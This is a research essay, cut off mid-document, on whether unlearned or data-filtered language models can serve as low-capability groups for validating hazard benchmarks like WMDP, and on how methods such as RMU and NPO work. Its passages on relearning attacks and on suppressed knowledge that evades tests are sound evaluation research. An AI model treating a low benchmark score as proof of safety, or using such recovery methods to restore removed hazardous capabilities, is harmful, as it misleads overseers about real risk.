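# Unlearned and data-filtered language models as low-capability reference groups for hazard benchmarks

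## Testing a hazard benchmark with groups of known ability

A hazard benchmark tests how far an AI model could help somebody cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on computer systems. Most of these benchmarks test large language models, which learn to predict the next word in huge quantities of text and pick up much of the knowledge it contains. The scores are useful only if models that score higher could do more damage. One way to check is to give the benchmark to some models that have the dangerous ability and some that lack it, and see whether the first group scores higher.

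Strong models are easy to find. A low-capability group is harder to get, because its models should lack the dangerous ability but still read, reason and take tests like any other model. Researchers can try to make such models by removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model (unlearning) or by keeping it out of the training data (data filtering). How useful the comparison is depends on whether these models actually lack the dangerous ability or only appear to.

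### Why nobody can check the scores against outcomes

An employer can check whether an aptitude test works by giving it to applicants, waiting a year, and comparing the scores with how well each person does the job. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call this criterion-oriented validation. It requires a criterion, which is an independent measure of what the tester cares about.

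Hazard benchmarks have no real-world outcome measure to validate their scores. There is no set of biological attacks, some aided by a model and some not, to compare scores with, and running the experiment would be unethical. Attacks on computer systems are common, but records of them rarely include how much a particular model contributed. A capability can also exist for years without anyone using it, so even a long period without harm would be weak evidence that a high-scoring model is safe.

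Cronbach and Meehl use "construct" for an attribute that a tester postulates and cannot observe directly, such as anxiety, and "construct validity" for the argument that a test measures it. This argument rests on many indirect findings that together make one interpretation of the score more believable than its rivals. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. It holds that most of the capabilities that benchmarks target are theoretical properties that do not translate straightforwardly into a set of questions.

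Benchmark developers have been slow to adopt this kind of testing. Freiesleben (2026) writes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that language model researchers have largely ignored the standards psychologists use. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity. They also found that 35.2% included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline.

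### Known groups

Comparing groups, now usually called known-groups validation, is one of the simplest methods that Cronbach and Meehl list. If there is good reason to expect two groups to differ in some attribute, a test of that attribute should show the difference. Their example is Thurstone and Chave's scale of attitudes toward the church, on which church members and people who did not attend scored differently. Some people attend out of habit, so churchgoing is not the same as the attitude, but similar scores from the two groups would still have cast serious doubt on the scale.

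Boateng and colleagues (2018) describe a more everyday case in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*. They tested their questionnaire on household water insecurity in Kenya, comparing households with and without *E. coli* in their drinking water. Households with contaminated water scored higher on average, as earlier research had led them to expect.

This is convincing because the households were grouped by bacteria rather than by the questionnaire. *Translation, validation, and comparison of genetic knowledge scales in Greek and German* instead grouped people by how they rated their own knowledge of genetic technologies. In the German sample, 36 people rated their knowledge as low and 141 rated it as high, and the questionnaires clearly separated the two groups (p < 0.001). But anyone who misjudges their own knowledge ends up in the wrong group, so the result is only as reliable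 as the self-ratings. A low-capability group of language models raises the same concern about who assigned the label and on what evidence.

Known-groups studies can also predict where no difference should appear, to check that a test doesn't separate groups that are alike. *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement* (2026), a Swedish study of a scale that measures how much nursing care patients need, predicted that some wards would score higher than others and that two stroke wards with similar patients would score the same.

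Cronbach and Meehl expect only a coarse match between group and score, because real groups overlap, and they treat too close a match as a sign that something is wrong. For example, an intelligence test item that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect because it would measure little more than age. They also point out that a disappointing correlation between two tests does not show whether the fault lies in one of the tests or in the idea behind both. Similarly, if a hazard benchmark fails to separate a low-capability group from a high-capability one, the benchmark may be bad, or the first group may be more capable than assumed.

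Boateng and colleagues count known-groups comparison as one of four indicators of construct validity and advise researchers to examine at least two.

### WMDP, a benchmark with two jobs

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a hazard benchmark that anyone can run. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to produce. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives the total as 4,157 questions, which matches a breakdown in the paper's appendix: 1,520 in biology, 2,225 in cybersecurity and only 412 in chemistry.

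The benchmark is called a "proxy" because a public test could not contain real instructions for weapons. The writers instead asked about knowledge that is next to the dangerous material, leads up to it or forms a component of it. They also removed 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release.

Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. On a set of 1,520 questions, it would score between about 23% and 27% in 95% of attempts. If a model reliably answers a share *k* of the questions correctly and chooses at random on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, or 62.5% when *k* is one half. This is a simplification, because a model can often rule out one or two options on questions it can't reliably answer.

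Li and colleagues count as a model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. A model therefore cannot lower its score just by writing a refusal.

Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use, but that a model with a high score may still be harmless, because it may be unable to put the pieces of knowledge together in the right order.

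WMDP also serves as a target for unlearning. A method succeeds if it lowers a model's WMDP score while preserving its results on tests such as MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark. This is useful for developing unlearning methods but makes WMDP harder to validate, because the models most readily available as a low-capability group were altered until they did badly on WMDP, sometimes with a corpus that was also used to produce the questions. Li and colleagues made no unlearned models for chemistry because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to general ability.

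### Unlearning, filtering, relearning and elicitation

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. It uses a forget set, the material the model should not know, and a retain set, the material it should still know. The technique grew out of privacy law and at first dealt mostly with individual records or facts. Li and colleagues wanted to remove an entire domain. Their method, RMU, disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text and keeps it steady on harmless text.

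Data filtering happens earlier than unlearning. The developer leaves the forget set out of the training data, so the model does not learn it from there, though it may still pick up fragments elsewhere. Few people outside the companies and institutes that train models can do this.

Relearning happens when further training restores a model's missing knowledge. Li and colleagues say their method does not prevent this in models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, are public. They see the same weakness in data filtering, because an adversary can restore the missing information by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples.

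Elicitation is what a tester does to bring out a model's abilities, such as improving prompts, providing tools, allowing repeated attempts and sometimes training the model further. It matters because a score always reflects both the model and the tester. Even small changes in wording can change a language model's answers, so Li and colleagues ran every model with the same standard prompts.

### Why use a modified model at all

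Weaker models are the obvious choice for the low-ability group, but they are worse at nearly everything, not only at virology. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed a large set of public benchmark results and found that model size predicts scores so strongly that statistical estimates of separate "capabilities" tended to become estimates of size. If a benchmark separates a large model from a small one, we therefore can't tell from that comparison whether it measures hazardous knowledge or size. Weaker models can also fail for more mundane reasons. Bean and colleagues note that complicated instructions lower weaker models' scores disproportionately, and that 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review require an output format that can itself be hard for a model.

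Human novices are an even worse match, because someone with no training in biology differs from a language model in memory, reading speed, general knowledge and practically every other trait that could affect a multiple-choice score.

A modified model can come much closer. An unlearned model has the same architecture and original training as its unmodified counterpart, plus a short extra training phase. The ideal counterpart for a filtered model is one that the developer trained by the same recipe on the same data plus the forget set. In both cases the experimenter knows at least what changed in training.

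Close matching matters more for models than for people. In a study with hundreds of households, differences in income, family size and so on may partly average out. A low-capability group of language models may have only two or three members, often descended from the same parent, so differences don't average out and matching has to control for them.

Researchers can also try to remove a model's knowledge of virology and test it again, which psychologists cannot do with a person. This makes the comparison more like an experiment than a survey. Freiesleben describes the psychologist Denny Borsboom's account of validity, on which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. Freiesleben doubts that researchers can meet that standard for an attribute as broad as reasoning in a language model. Knowledge of a defined body of text is a narrower attribute,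 and changing it while holding the rest fixed would test the causal claim about as directly as possible.

### The argument in four premises

The case for using a modified model as the low group runs as follows.

1. The modification targets the hazardous capability that the benchmark claims to measure.
2. The modified model lacks that capability.
3. The modified model and its unmodified counterpart are otherwise alike.
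4. The benchmark, as the tester runs it, draws out what each model can do.

So if the unmodified model scores clearly higher, the gap is evidence that the benchmark measures the capability.

Li and colleagues found such a gap. An early version of their method, then called CUT, lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3%. Corrected for guessing with the simple formula, the score fell from 54% to about 6%. The MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

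Those numbers support WMDP less strongly than they appear to. Premise 1 is doubtful wherever the hazard requires more than knowledge, because CUT targeted knowledge, and Li and colleagues say that knowledge is not enough to make a weapon. A low score alone cannot establish premise 2, because a model could also score low if the knowledge were still in its weights but the test failed to elicit it. It would be circular to use WMDP to certify the low group and then use that group to certify WMDP. On premise 3, the overall MMLU score hides a steep drop in virology and computer security, the general subjects closest to what CUT was meant to remove. Premise 4 concerns the tester's effort, which was small if the test used only a single standard prompt.

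One premise can also fail while another holds. A filtered model might satisfy premise 3 almost perfectly but violate premise 2 because it inferred the hazardous material from ordinary biology textbooks. Unlearning might permanently remove a model's hazardous knowledge, but also much of its general ability.

### How far anyone has done this

Nobody appears to have published a formal known-groups validation of a hazard benchmark with unlearned or filtered models as the low group, though several studies come close. Such a validation would require choosing the models in advance, showing by some means other than the benchmark that the low group has low capability, predicting the gap in scores between the groups, and predicting where there should be no gap.

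Language model researchers have used known-groups validation. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), a study of how much basis there is for relying on a model's advice, uses 40 prompts in four groups of ten, which experts had ranked from no warrant to strong warrant. In a robustness check, five of the six models' ratings rose in the predicted order. But the study's groups consist of prompts rather than models, and its topic is not hazard.

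Other researchers have used filtered models to find benchmark questions that a model can guess without the relevant knowledge. This is close to what Boateng and colleagues call item discrimination, which is the share of the high group that answers a question correctly minus the share of the low group that does. Any question where the difference is near zero needs close review. Evo 2, a model of genome sequences, has also been proposed as a "controlled safety baseline".

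The nearest case is in Li and colleagues' own paper, where modified models help to validate a hazard benchmark. They kept the 122 sensitive biology questions as a private test and ran Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B on it, each before and after unlearning. Scores on the private questions were close to scores on the public ones every time, and Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. But this compares two sets of questions from the same writing process and in the same format. Scores on both would fall together if unlearning had merely damaged the models' ability to answer multiple-choice biology questions.

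## What it means for a model to lack a capability

A low score alone cannot show that a modified model lacks the hazardous capability, because models in very different conditions can get the same score.

### Five states behind one score

Imagine five models that each score 25% on WMDP's biology questions, no better than guessing. They could be in five different states:

- Never learned: the training data did not contain the knowledge, and the model has no other route to it.
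- Learned and removed: the model once had the knowledge, but its weights no longer carry it.
- Learned and suppressed: the weights still carry the knowledge, but the model's ordinary answers do not show it.
- Present but not elicited: nobody has hidden the knowledge, but the test fails to bring it out, perhaps because of a badly worded prompt.
- Not stored but reachable: the weights do not hold the answer, but the model can work it out from other things it knows or find it in a document that a user supplies.

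It is hard to be sure that a model never learned something. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) describes the ideal reference as a model trained from scratch on text that provably excludes the topic, and concludes that none exists. Its tests use questions about invented authors, whom no model can have read about. Such questions are a good way to check a tool for detecting knowledge, but a hazard benchmark needs questions about real biology.

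Knowledge is suppressed if someone changed the model to stop it answering, and unelicited if a better test would be enough to bring it out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and "absent" if the model needs training to acquire it. According to Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a few steps of fine-tuning can reverse current unlearning methods. This makes the distinction awkward for unlearned models, because a capability could count as "absent" whether the model needs a few steps of fine-tuning or extensive training in biology.

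### What unlearning methods try to do

Many unlearning methods do not aim to remove knowledge from the weights. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts methods by their intention and calls those that do aim for this "removal-intended". The best known of these is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text of the forget set less probable.

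Suppression-intended methods are meant to control what a model does with knowledge that its weights may still encode. Some train the model to reply "I don't know", and others train it on wrong answers. Ren and colleagues also put Li and colleagues' RMU in this group, because it disturbs the model's internal activity without trying to erase the knowledge. Under this classification, the unlearned models that accompany WMDP were made with a method intended to suppress knowledge.

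A method meant to remove knowledge from a model may only suppress it. Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent only suppresses knowledge in practice. They describe an experiment on questions about fictional authors, in which the model's internal activity on "forgotten" questions formed a separate cluster, far from its activity on questions it had never seen. If the model had lost the knowledge, its activity should have been similar for both kinds of question. Apparently, the model still detected the forgotten topic, and this triggered bad answers.

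*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that removal is difficult because nobody can find a fact in a model's weights and delete it like a row in a database. When researchers speak of removing data, they typically mean training a new model without it, so the new model never learned the material rather than forgot it. Ren and colleagues add that no theory currently guarantees removal from a large language model, and no test conclusively verifies it. There may therefore be no large language model confirmed to be in the "learned and removed" state.

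### Absence as no information in the weights

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the strictest definition of absence. A fact is absent from a model's weights if the weights would have been the same had the fact been different.

One example is the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO), which is 1948. In a hypothetical world, it is 1949 and every encyclopedia gives that year. Developers in each world could train a model in the same way and then make it unlearn the date. If unlearning removes the fact, the weights of the two models should differ only because of randomness in training, and nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from.

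In symbols, *Y* is the answer, *θ* is the weights after training and *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning. Unlearning fully removes the fact if and only if

*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If both years are equally likely to begin with, the answer is worth one bit. A model that always gives the right year carries the whole bit. If somebody can extract the right year from the unlearned weights 90% of the time, the weights still carry at least 0.53 bits. At zero, no prompt, inspection of the weights or further training on unrelated facts can beat a coin toss.

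This definition excludes models that only suppress what they know. A model computes its answers from its weights and the prompt, so the answers cannot carry more information about the fact than these supply, but they can carry much less. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) shows mathematically that unlearning can push the information in a model's outputs close to zero by changing only the part that turns internal activity into words, while the information in the internal activity stays above a fixed minimum. When Deeb and Roger tested unlearned models, training them on unrelated facts restored at least 88% of the accuracy on knowledge from the original training.

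The definition only covers facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model that was never trained on the WHO's founding date can still rule out a date a million years ago, because it has learned roughly what the WHO is. Its weights therefore contain some information about the founding date.

The same problem arises when a fact follows from other facts. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), gives the example of a model that "forgets" that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can still deduce that Mount Fuji is a volcano, and its weights still carry information about that fact.

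Hazard benchmarks contain many questions of this kind. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP before using it because some questions tested skills and others drew on the same pieces of information. They also say their evaluation does not cover unlearning broad capabilities, such as coding.

We could fix the definition by asking whether the weights carry more information about the answer than the retained knowledge provides, but measuring that would require a model that has only the retained knowledge.

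### Absence as matching a model that was never taught

Under the counterfactual definition, a model lacks the knowledge in a forget set if it behaves like a model trained without that set. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and should reserve it for cases that meet this definition.

Given training data *D* and a precisely specified forget set *F*, unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained from scratch on *D* without *F*. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so even two runs on the same data give different weights. Exact equality is rarely attainable for large models, so most researchers allow a small distance between the distributions, measured on either the models' weights or their behaviour.

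Yoon and colleagues think most of what researchers now call unlearning should be called something else, such as suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal. They classify WMDP as a measure of capability suppression, because a lower score counts as success and there is no well-defined set of training data to delete. They accept that retraining a frontier model is often too expensive, but say researchers should then name the best available substitute and state what it approximates. They also agree that keeping a model from answering is often good enough for a product, but object to calling it unlearning.

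A lower score does not always make a model a better low-capability reference. A model that was never taught the material may still get some questions partly right from context. If it scores 35% on a benchmark and an unlearned model scores 25%, the unlearned model is further from genuine ignorance than its low score makes it appear.

The definition has a serious drawback for hazard benchmarks, because the retrained model used as the reference may be capable. Yoon and colleagues accept that if the same information appears elsewhere in the retained data, both the retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should be able to answer. That makes sense for a legal request to delete somebody's data, but for a hazard benchmark it means that a correctly unlearned model could still be dangerous.

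Bogen and colleagues give the harmless example of CommonCanvas, an image model whose training data contained no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model can still generate images of him because he appeared in people's personal photographs. They also point out that somebody has to decide what the forget set includes. The capability survives if the set is too narrow, but a set that is too broad makes the model lose much more than anyone intended, and the resulting low group would no longer match its unmodified counterpart in general biology.

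### Absence as a high cost of recovery

Under the practical definition, a model lacks a capability if restoring that capability to the level of the unmodified counterpart would take more than a stated amount of data, computing and effort. This definition does not depend on what the weights contain.

Lee and colleagues use a standard close to this. They judge an unlearned model by its "elicited" performance, measured by fine-tuning it on the forget set at several learning rates and taking the best result. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, add that evaluators should declare thresholds in advance for how much of the target may remain, how much useful ability the model must keep, and how much unrelated behaviour may change. The model passes only if it meets all three thresholds under every stated condition of access, including after later updates.

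This definition works for skills and guessable facts as well as for arbitrary dates. It may also be closer to what safety requires. Deeb and Roger concede that removing information completely might be unnecessary and that making it hard enough to access could suffice.

A weakness of using fine-tuning to test whether a model lacks a capability is that the result depends on the training budget. Even an untrained network could acquire the capability with enough data and compute. An unlearning method that only slows down fine-tuning could also pass the test while leaving the knowledge in the model.

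Deeb and Roger raise a related problem with measuring relearning time. The number of training steps a model needs to regain a capability does not by itself show whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned it afresh. A model that was never taught the knowledge would provide a comparison. If that model takes much longer to reach the same level, the unlearned model probably had a head start.

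### Where the definitions disagree

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that separates matching outputs from matching weights. They trained a small model on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on only the English, as a reference that was never taught Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical.

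Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had now lost its Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained it and the English-only model on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned significantly faster. A fresh network that they trained to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as fast as that model did, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights.

The definitions also disagree about several other kinds of model that might end up in a low group:

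| Model | No information in the weights | Matches a never-taught model | Recovery costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, with outputs like those of a never-taught model | Has the capability | Lacks it by outputs, has it by weights | Has it if the budget covers brief fine-tuning |
| Scores far below chance | Has it | Has it, unless the never-taught model scores as low | Probably has it |
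| Ignorant of the facts, but can use a paper | Lacks it | Lacks it | Has it if the budget includes the paper |
| Infers a filtered fact from ordinary biology | Definition does not apply | Lacks it | Has it |

A score far below chance is evidence of knowledge, even though it looks like very successful unlearning. Suppose a model gets only 5% of four-option questions right. A model without the relevant knowledge would get about 25%, so this one must somehow be avoiding the right answers. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options, each answer carries about 0.21 bits of information about the correct option, as much as an answer from a model that gets half of the questions right.

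This could easily happen with methods that train a model against the correct answers, because such training can leave a trace of those answers. It could also happen without any such trace, if the question writers chose wrong options that mislead an ignorant model. A never-taught reference can help distinguish the two explanations, and researchers can compare the probabilities that each model gives to the correct answer as well as the scores.

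*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models that learn to use language without learning facts about named things. They are trained on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events, and they are meant to work from evidence that the user supplies. A similar model for virology might score at chance on WMDP but still be useful to somebody who already has the right papers.

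Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this is a general limit of unlearning. They call the return of missing knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning" and point out that it can happen even to a model that has never seen the material. Such a model is not capable under the informational definition, because its weights contain nothing about the facts, or under the counterfactual definition, because a never-taught reference could use the paper equally well. Under the practical definition, recovering the knowledge may take no more effort than finding the paper. An open-book test, which puts the relevant document in the prompt, directly measures a model's ability to use it.

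Shumailov and colleagues also illustrate inference with a toy world in which a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", which it uses for other animals, so a user can reintroduce the tiger by describing it as a big, striped cat. Removing "striped" as well would make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

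*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) turns this into a formal requirement. A fact is "deeply" unlearned only if it cannot be derived from the facts the model retains using a given set of logical rules. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) notes that two widely used unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, do not account for whether a model can reconstruct the target from related knowledge. It proposes tracing each target back to its supporting facts and removing only some of them.

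A filtered model that infers a hazardous fact from other facts poses the same problem on a larger scale. Those other facts may be in any biology textbook, and removing enough of them to prevent the inference would make the model a poor match for its unmodified counterpart. The definitions also disagree most sharply about this case. The model lacks the capability under the counterfactual definition, because it is itself a never-taught reference, but it can still give the answer.

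### Which definition the validation needs

The right definition of lacking a capability depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. WMDP measures stored knowledge, so its low-capability group should consist of models whose weights do not contain that knowledge. This informational definition excludes models in which the knowledge is present but suppressed.

Suppose that a suppressed model scores low on WMDP and its unmodified counterpart scores high, even though both hold the same knowledge. The gap must then come from whatever is hiding the knowledge, and an ideal test of stored knowledge would have given both models the same score. A tester who believed that the suppressed model was ignorant would wrongly take the gap as evidence that the benchmark measures knowledge.

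A suppressed model would be a fair member of the low group if WMDP were meant to measure only the knowledge a model shows when asked a plain question. But that measure would be of little use in judging hazard, because a determined user will not stop at plain questions.

Testers need the counterfactual definition as well as the informational one, because many WMDP questions are partly guessable. For facts that nobody could guess, a never-taught reference meets the informational standard if the filter missed nothing, since its weights never depended on the answers. For the other questions, its score shows how well a model can do with general knowledge and guessing. Testers should therefore expect the low group to score the same as the reference, which may be well above 25%. The reference's ability to use a paper doesn't matter here, because WMDP doesn't supply any papers.

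A benchmark of practical assistance measures whether somebody could do more harm with the model than without it. That person may have papers, search tools and time for repeated attempts, and may be able to fine-tune the model if its weights are public. The practical definition fits this case best. The budget should cover everything the benchmark allows and everything the expected user could obtain. A filtered model that can reach the answer by reading or inference within that budget does not belong in the low-capability group, however carefully its developer filtered the data.

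A suppressed model might belong in the low-capability reference group if the benchmark concerns models that people can prompt through a company's website but cannot train. If no practical amount of prompting brings the capability back, the model cannot help those users, whatever its weights contain. Ren and colleagues likewise suggest that suppression may be enough for many deployed products. But if the company published the weights, users could fine-tune the model, and the tester would have to measure again how much effort it takes to recover the capability.

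## Unlearned models: how they are made and how low they score

The case for using unlearned models as a low-capability group rests largely on RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. A few hundred steps of RMU training bring an existing model's WMDP biology score close to chance and barely change its general test scores.

### How RMU works

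A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer computes new activations from them. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. RMU corrupts the activations for hazardous text early in the stack, so the later layers receive little usable information.

1. Choose a layer. Li and colleagues searched over the possible layers and settled on layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and layer 15 for Yi-34B.
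2. Draw a random direction and keep it fixed throughout training. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, argue that a new direction at every update would leave the activations roughly where they started, because successive pushes would be nearly unrelated.
3. Feed the model text from the forget set and adjust its weights so that the activations at the chosen layer move towards a scaled-up copy of the random direction.
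4. Feed it text from the retain set and adjust its weights so that the activations stay close to those of the original model.
5. Change only the chosen layer and the two before it. Within those layers, Li and colleagues change only the blocks they believe store knowledge.

Training minimises a single number, the loss:

*L* = *F* + *αR*

*F* = average over forget-set tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖²

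*R* = average over retain-set tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

Here *t* is a token, *h*(*t*) is its activations at the chosen layer in the model being trained, and *h*₀(*t*) is its activations at the same layer in a frozen copy of the original. The random direction **u** has length one, and *c* sets how far along **u** the activations should go. The squared double bars denote squared distance. Each average is over the tokens in a passage, then over passages. The weight *α* sets how much the retain term *R* counts relative to the forget term *F*.

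At the first step, the retain term *R* is zero because the model and its frozen copy are identical, so only the forget term changes the weights. The retain term starts to counteract those changes once they affect how the model processes harmless text. Both *c* and *α* need tuning for each model. Li and colleagues used *c* = 6.5 and *α* = 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, but *c* = 300 and *α* = 350 for Yi-34B.

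The biology forget set is a collection of research papers, including those on which the WMDP questions were based. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept those that scored 9 or more. They also built retain sets of general biology and computing text but trained on Wikipedia instead, because RMU worked better when the forget and retain texts were clearly different. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests this is likely because harmful and harmless texts that overlap activate much the same regions of the model. The drawback of using Wikipedia is that nothing in the loss specifically protects ordinary virology.

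RMU's predecessor, CUT, was meant to push activations on hazardous text towards a "novice-like" direction. Li and colleagues found that the effect came from making the activations larger, and that a random direction worked just as well. So an RMU model has not learned to process virology as a novice would, although that seems to be what a low group needs. Instead, its later layers receive activations that they can't usefully process. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues) shows mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it produces.

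### Three other methods

Gradient difference works on the model's outputs, combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Xu and colleagues express most unlearning methods as a weighted sum of a forget loss and a retain loss. In gradient difference, the forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the probability of a text can always go lower, and a long run can wreck the model.

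Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its forget loss as the average of

−(2/*β*) log *σ*(−*β* log *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The function *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *β* sets the strength of the brake. Differentiating this expression shows that each update points the same way as in gradient ascent but with weight 2*ρ*^*β*/(1 + *ρ*^*β*). The weight is 1 at the start. With *β* = 1, it falls to about 0.18 once the answer has become ten times less likely, so the model mostly leaves alone what it has already stopped producing. As *β* approaches zero, the brake disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

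Circuit breaking acts on activations, as RMU does, but without a fixed target. It trains the model until its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, while holding those on harmless text in place. Its developers designed it to interrupt harmful answers as the model produces them. Other researchers have since added it to models trained on filtered data.

Dang and colleagues argue that RMU and NPO have more in common than their formulas suggest. Adding a little random noise to a model's activations on a forget-set text raises the expected loss on that text by about half the noise variance times the total curvature of the loss. RMU, which pushes activations in a random direction, would then have roughly the same effect as NPO, which directly makes the right answer less likely. The derivation assumes small noise, but RMU's effect seems to come from making activations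 very large, so I would treat the argument as an analogy rather than a proof.

### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and reported these percentages, before and after:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
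| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The slightly different scores for CUT on Zephyr-7B come from the first release of the benchmark. Corrected for guessing, Zephyr-7B's biology score fell from about 52% to about 8%, and Yi-34B's fell from 67% to 8%.

The chemistry column is the best evidence in favour of these models. A clean method should not affect subjects it doesn't target, and RMU barely changed the chemistry scores, so it is unlikely to have simply broken the models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions. It also didn't remove biology knowledge in general. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's college biology questions fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%, although its virology score fell to chance.

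Older unlearning methods did much worse than RMU. Li and colleagues tried three of them on Zephyr-7B, and the best, SCRUB, lowered the biology score only to 43.8% and reduced the MMLU score by seven points. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades, the model's score fell from 7.33 to 1.43 with SCRUB, but only to 7.10 with RMU.

Li and colleagues describe the RMU scores as near random, which is fair, but in biology all three models score above the roughly 23% to 27% that pure guessing would usually produce. The models may have kept some knowledge, or they may be ruling out implausible options.

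Zephyr-7B scored only 44.0% on cybersecurity before unlearning, so the gap between the modified and unmodified models is 16 points, half the gap in biology. A cybersecurity benchmark that failed to separate these two models might just have too few questions.

### Newer methods

By 2026, researchers could lower WMDP scores to close to chance. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang and colleagues used a variant of RMU that adds a random vector to the original activations. It lowered Zephyr-7B's combined WMDP score for biology and cybersecurity from 54.4% to 25.6%, and its MMLU score from 58.4% to 55.9%. Mistral-7B's WMDP score fell from 55.7% to 25.5%, and its MMLU score fell by six points. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports scores close to chance in chemistry as well.

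*SAUL* (2026) compares four methods on Zephyr-7B after tuning each one until its average WMDP score was close to chance (25%). The averages differ by less than half a point, but the MMLU scores are 54.2%, 54.0%, 53.5% and, for a method built to resist relearning, 41.4%. Li and colleagues' RMU model kept 57.1% on MMLU with a WMDP average of nearly 30%, so removing the last few points above chance seems to lower MMLU noticeably. In experiments like this one, the researchers choose the low WMDP score in advance, so it can't be treated as a finding about what the model has lost.

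*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports the most impressive result for a low-capability group, using Deeb and Roger's deduplicated version of WMDP. Its best combination of techniques left a model scoring 22.8% on the biology questions and 64.5% on MMLU, and retraining raised the biology score only to 26.4%. Retraining undid far more of plain RMU's effect on the cybersecurity questions, where a model's score rose from 28.7% to 54.6%.

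*Beyond Forgetting* also shows that unlearned models matched on WMDP score can differ in ways unrelated to hazardous knowledge. When Dang and colleagues pushed hazardous activations towards a direction associated with truthfulness instead of a random one, Zephyr-7B's WMDP score still fell, to 28.2%. But its score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%, whereas the random direction left it about the same.

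The models used to test unlearning have changed less than the methods. Zephyr-7B, from 2023, is still the usual test case. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat, but these are also small or old by 2026 standards. Validating a benchmark for current frontier models would require an unlearned model of similar general ability, and results on Zephyr-7B don't show that RMU would work as well on such a model.

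### The claim that the knowledge is gone

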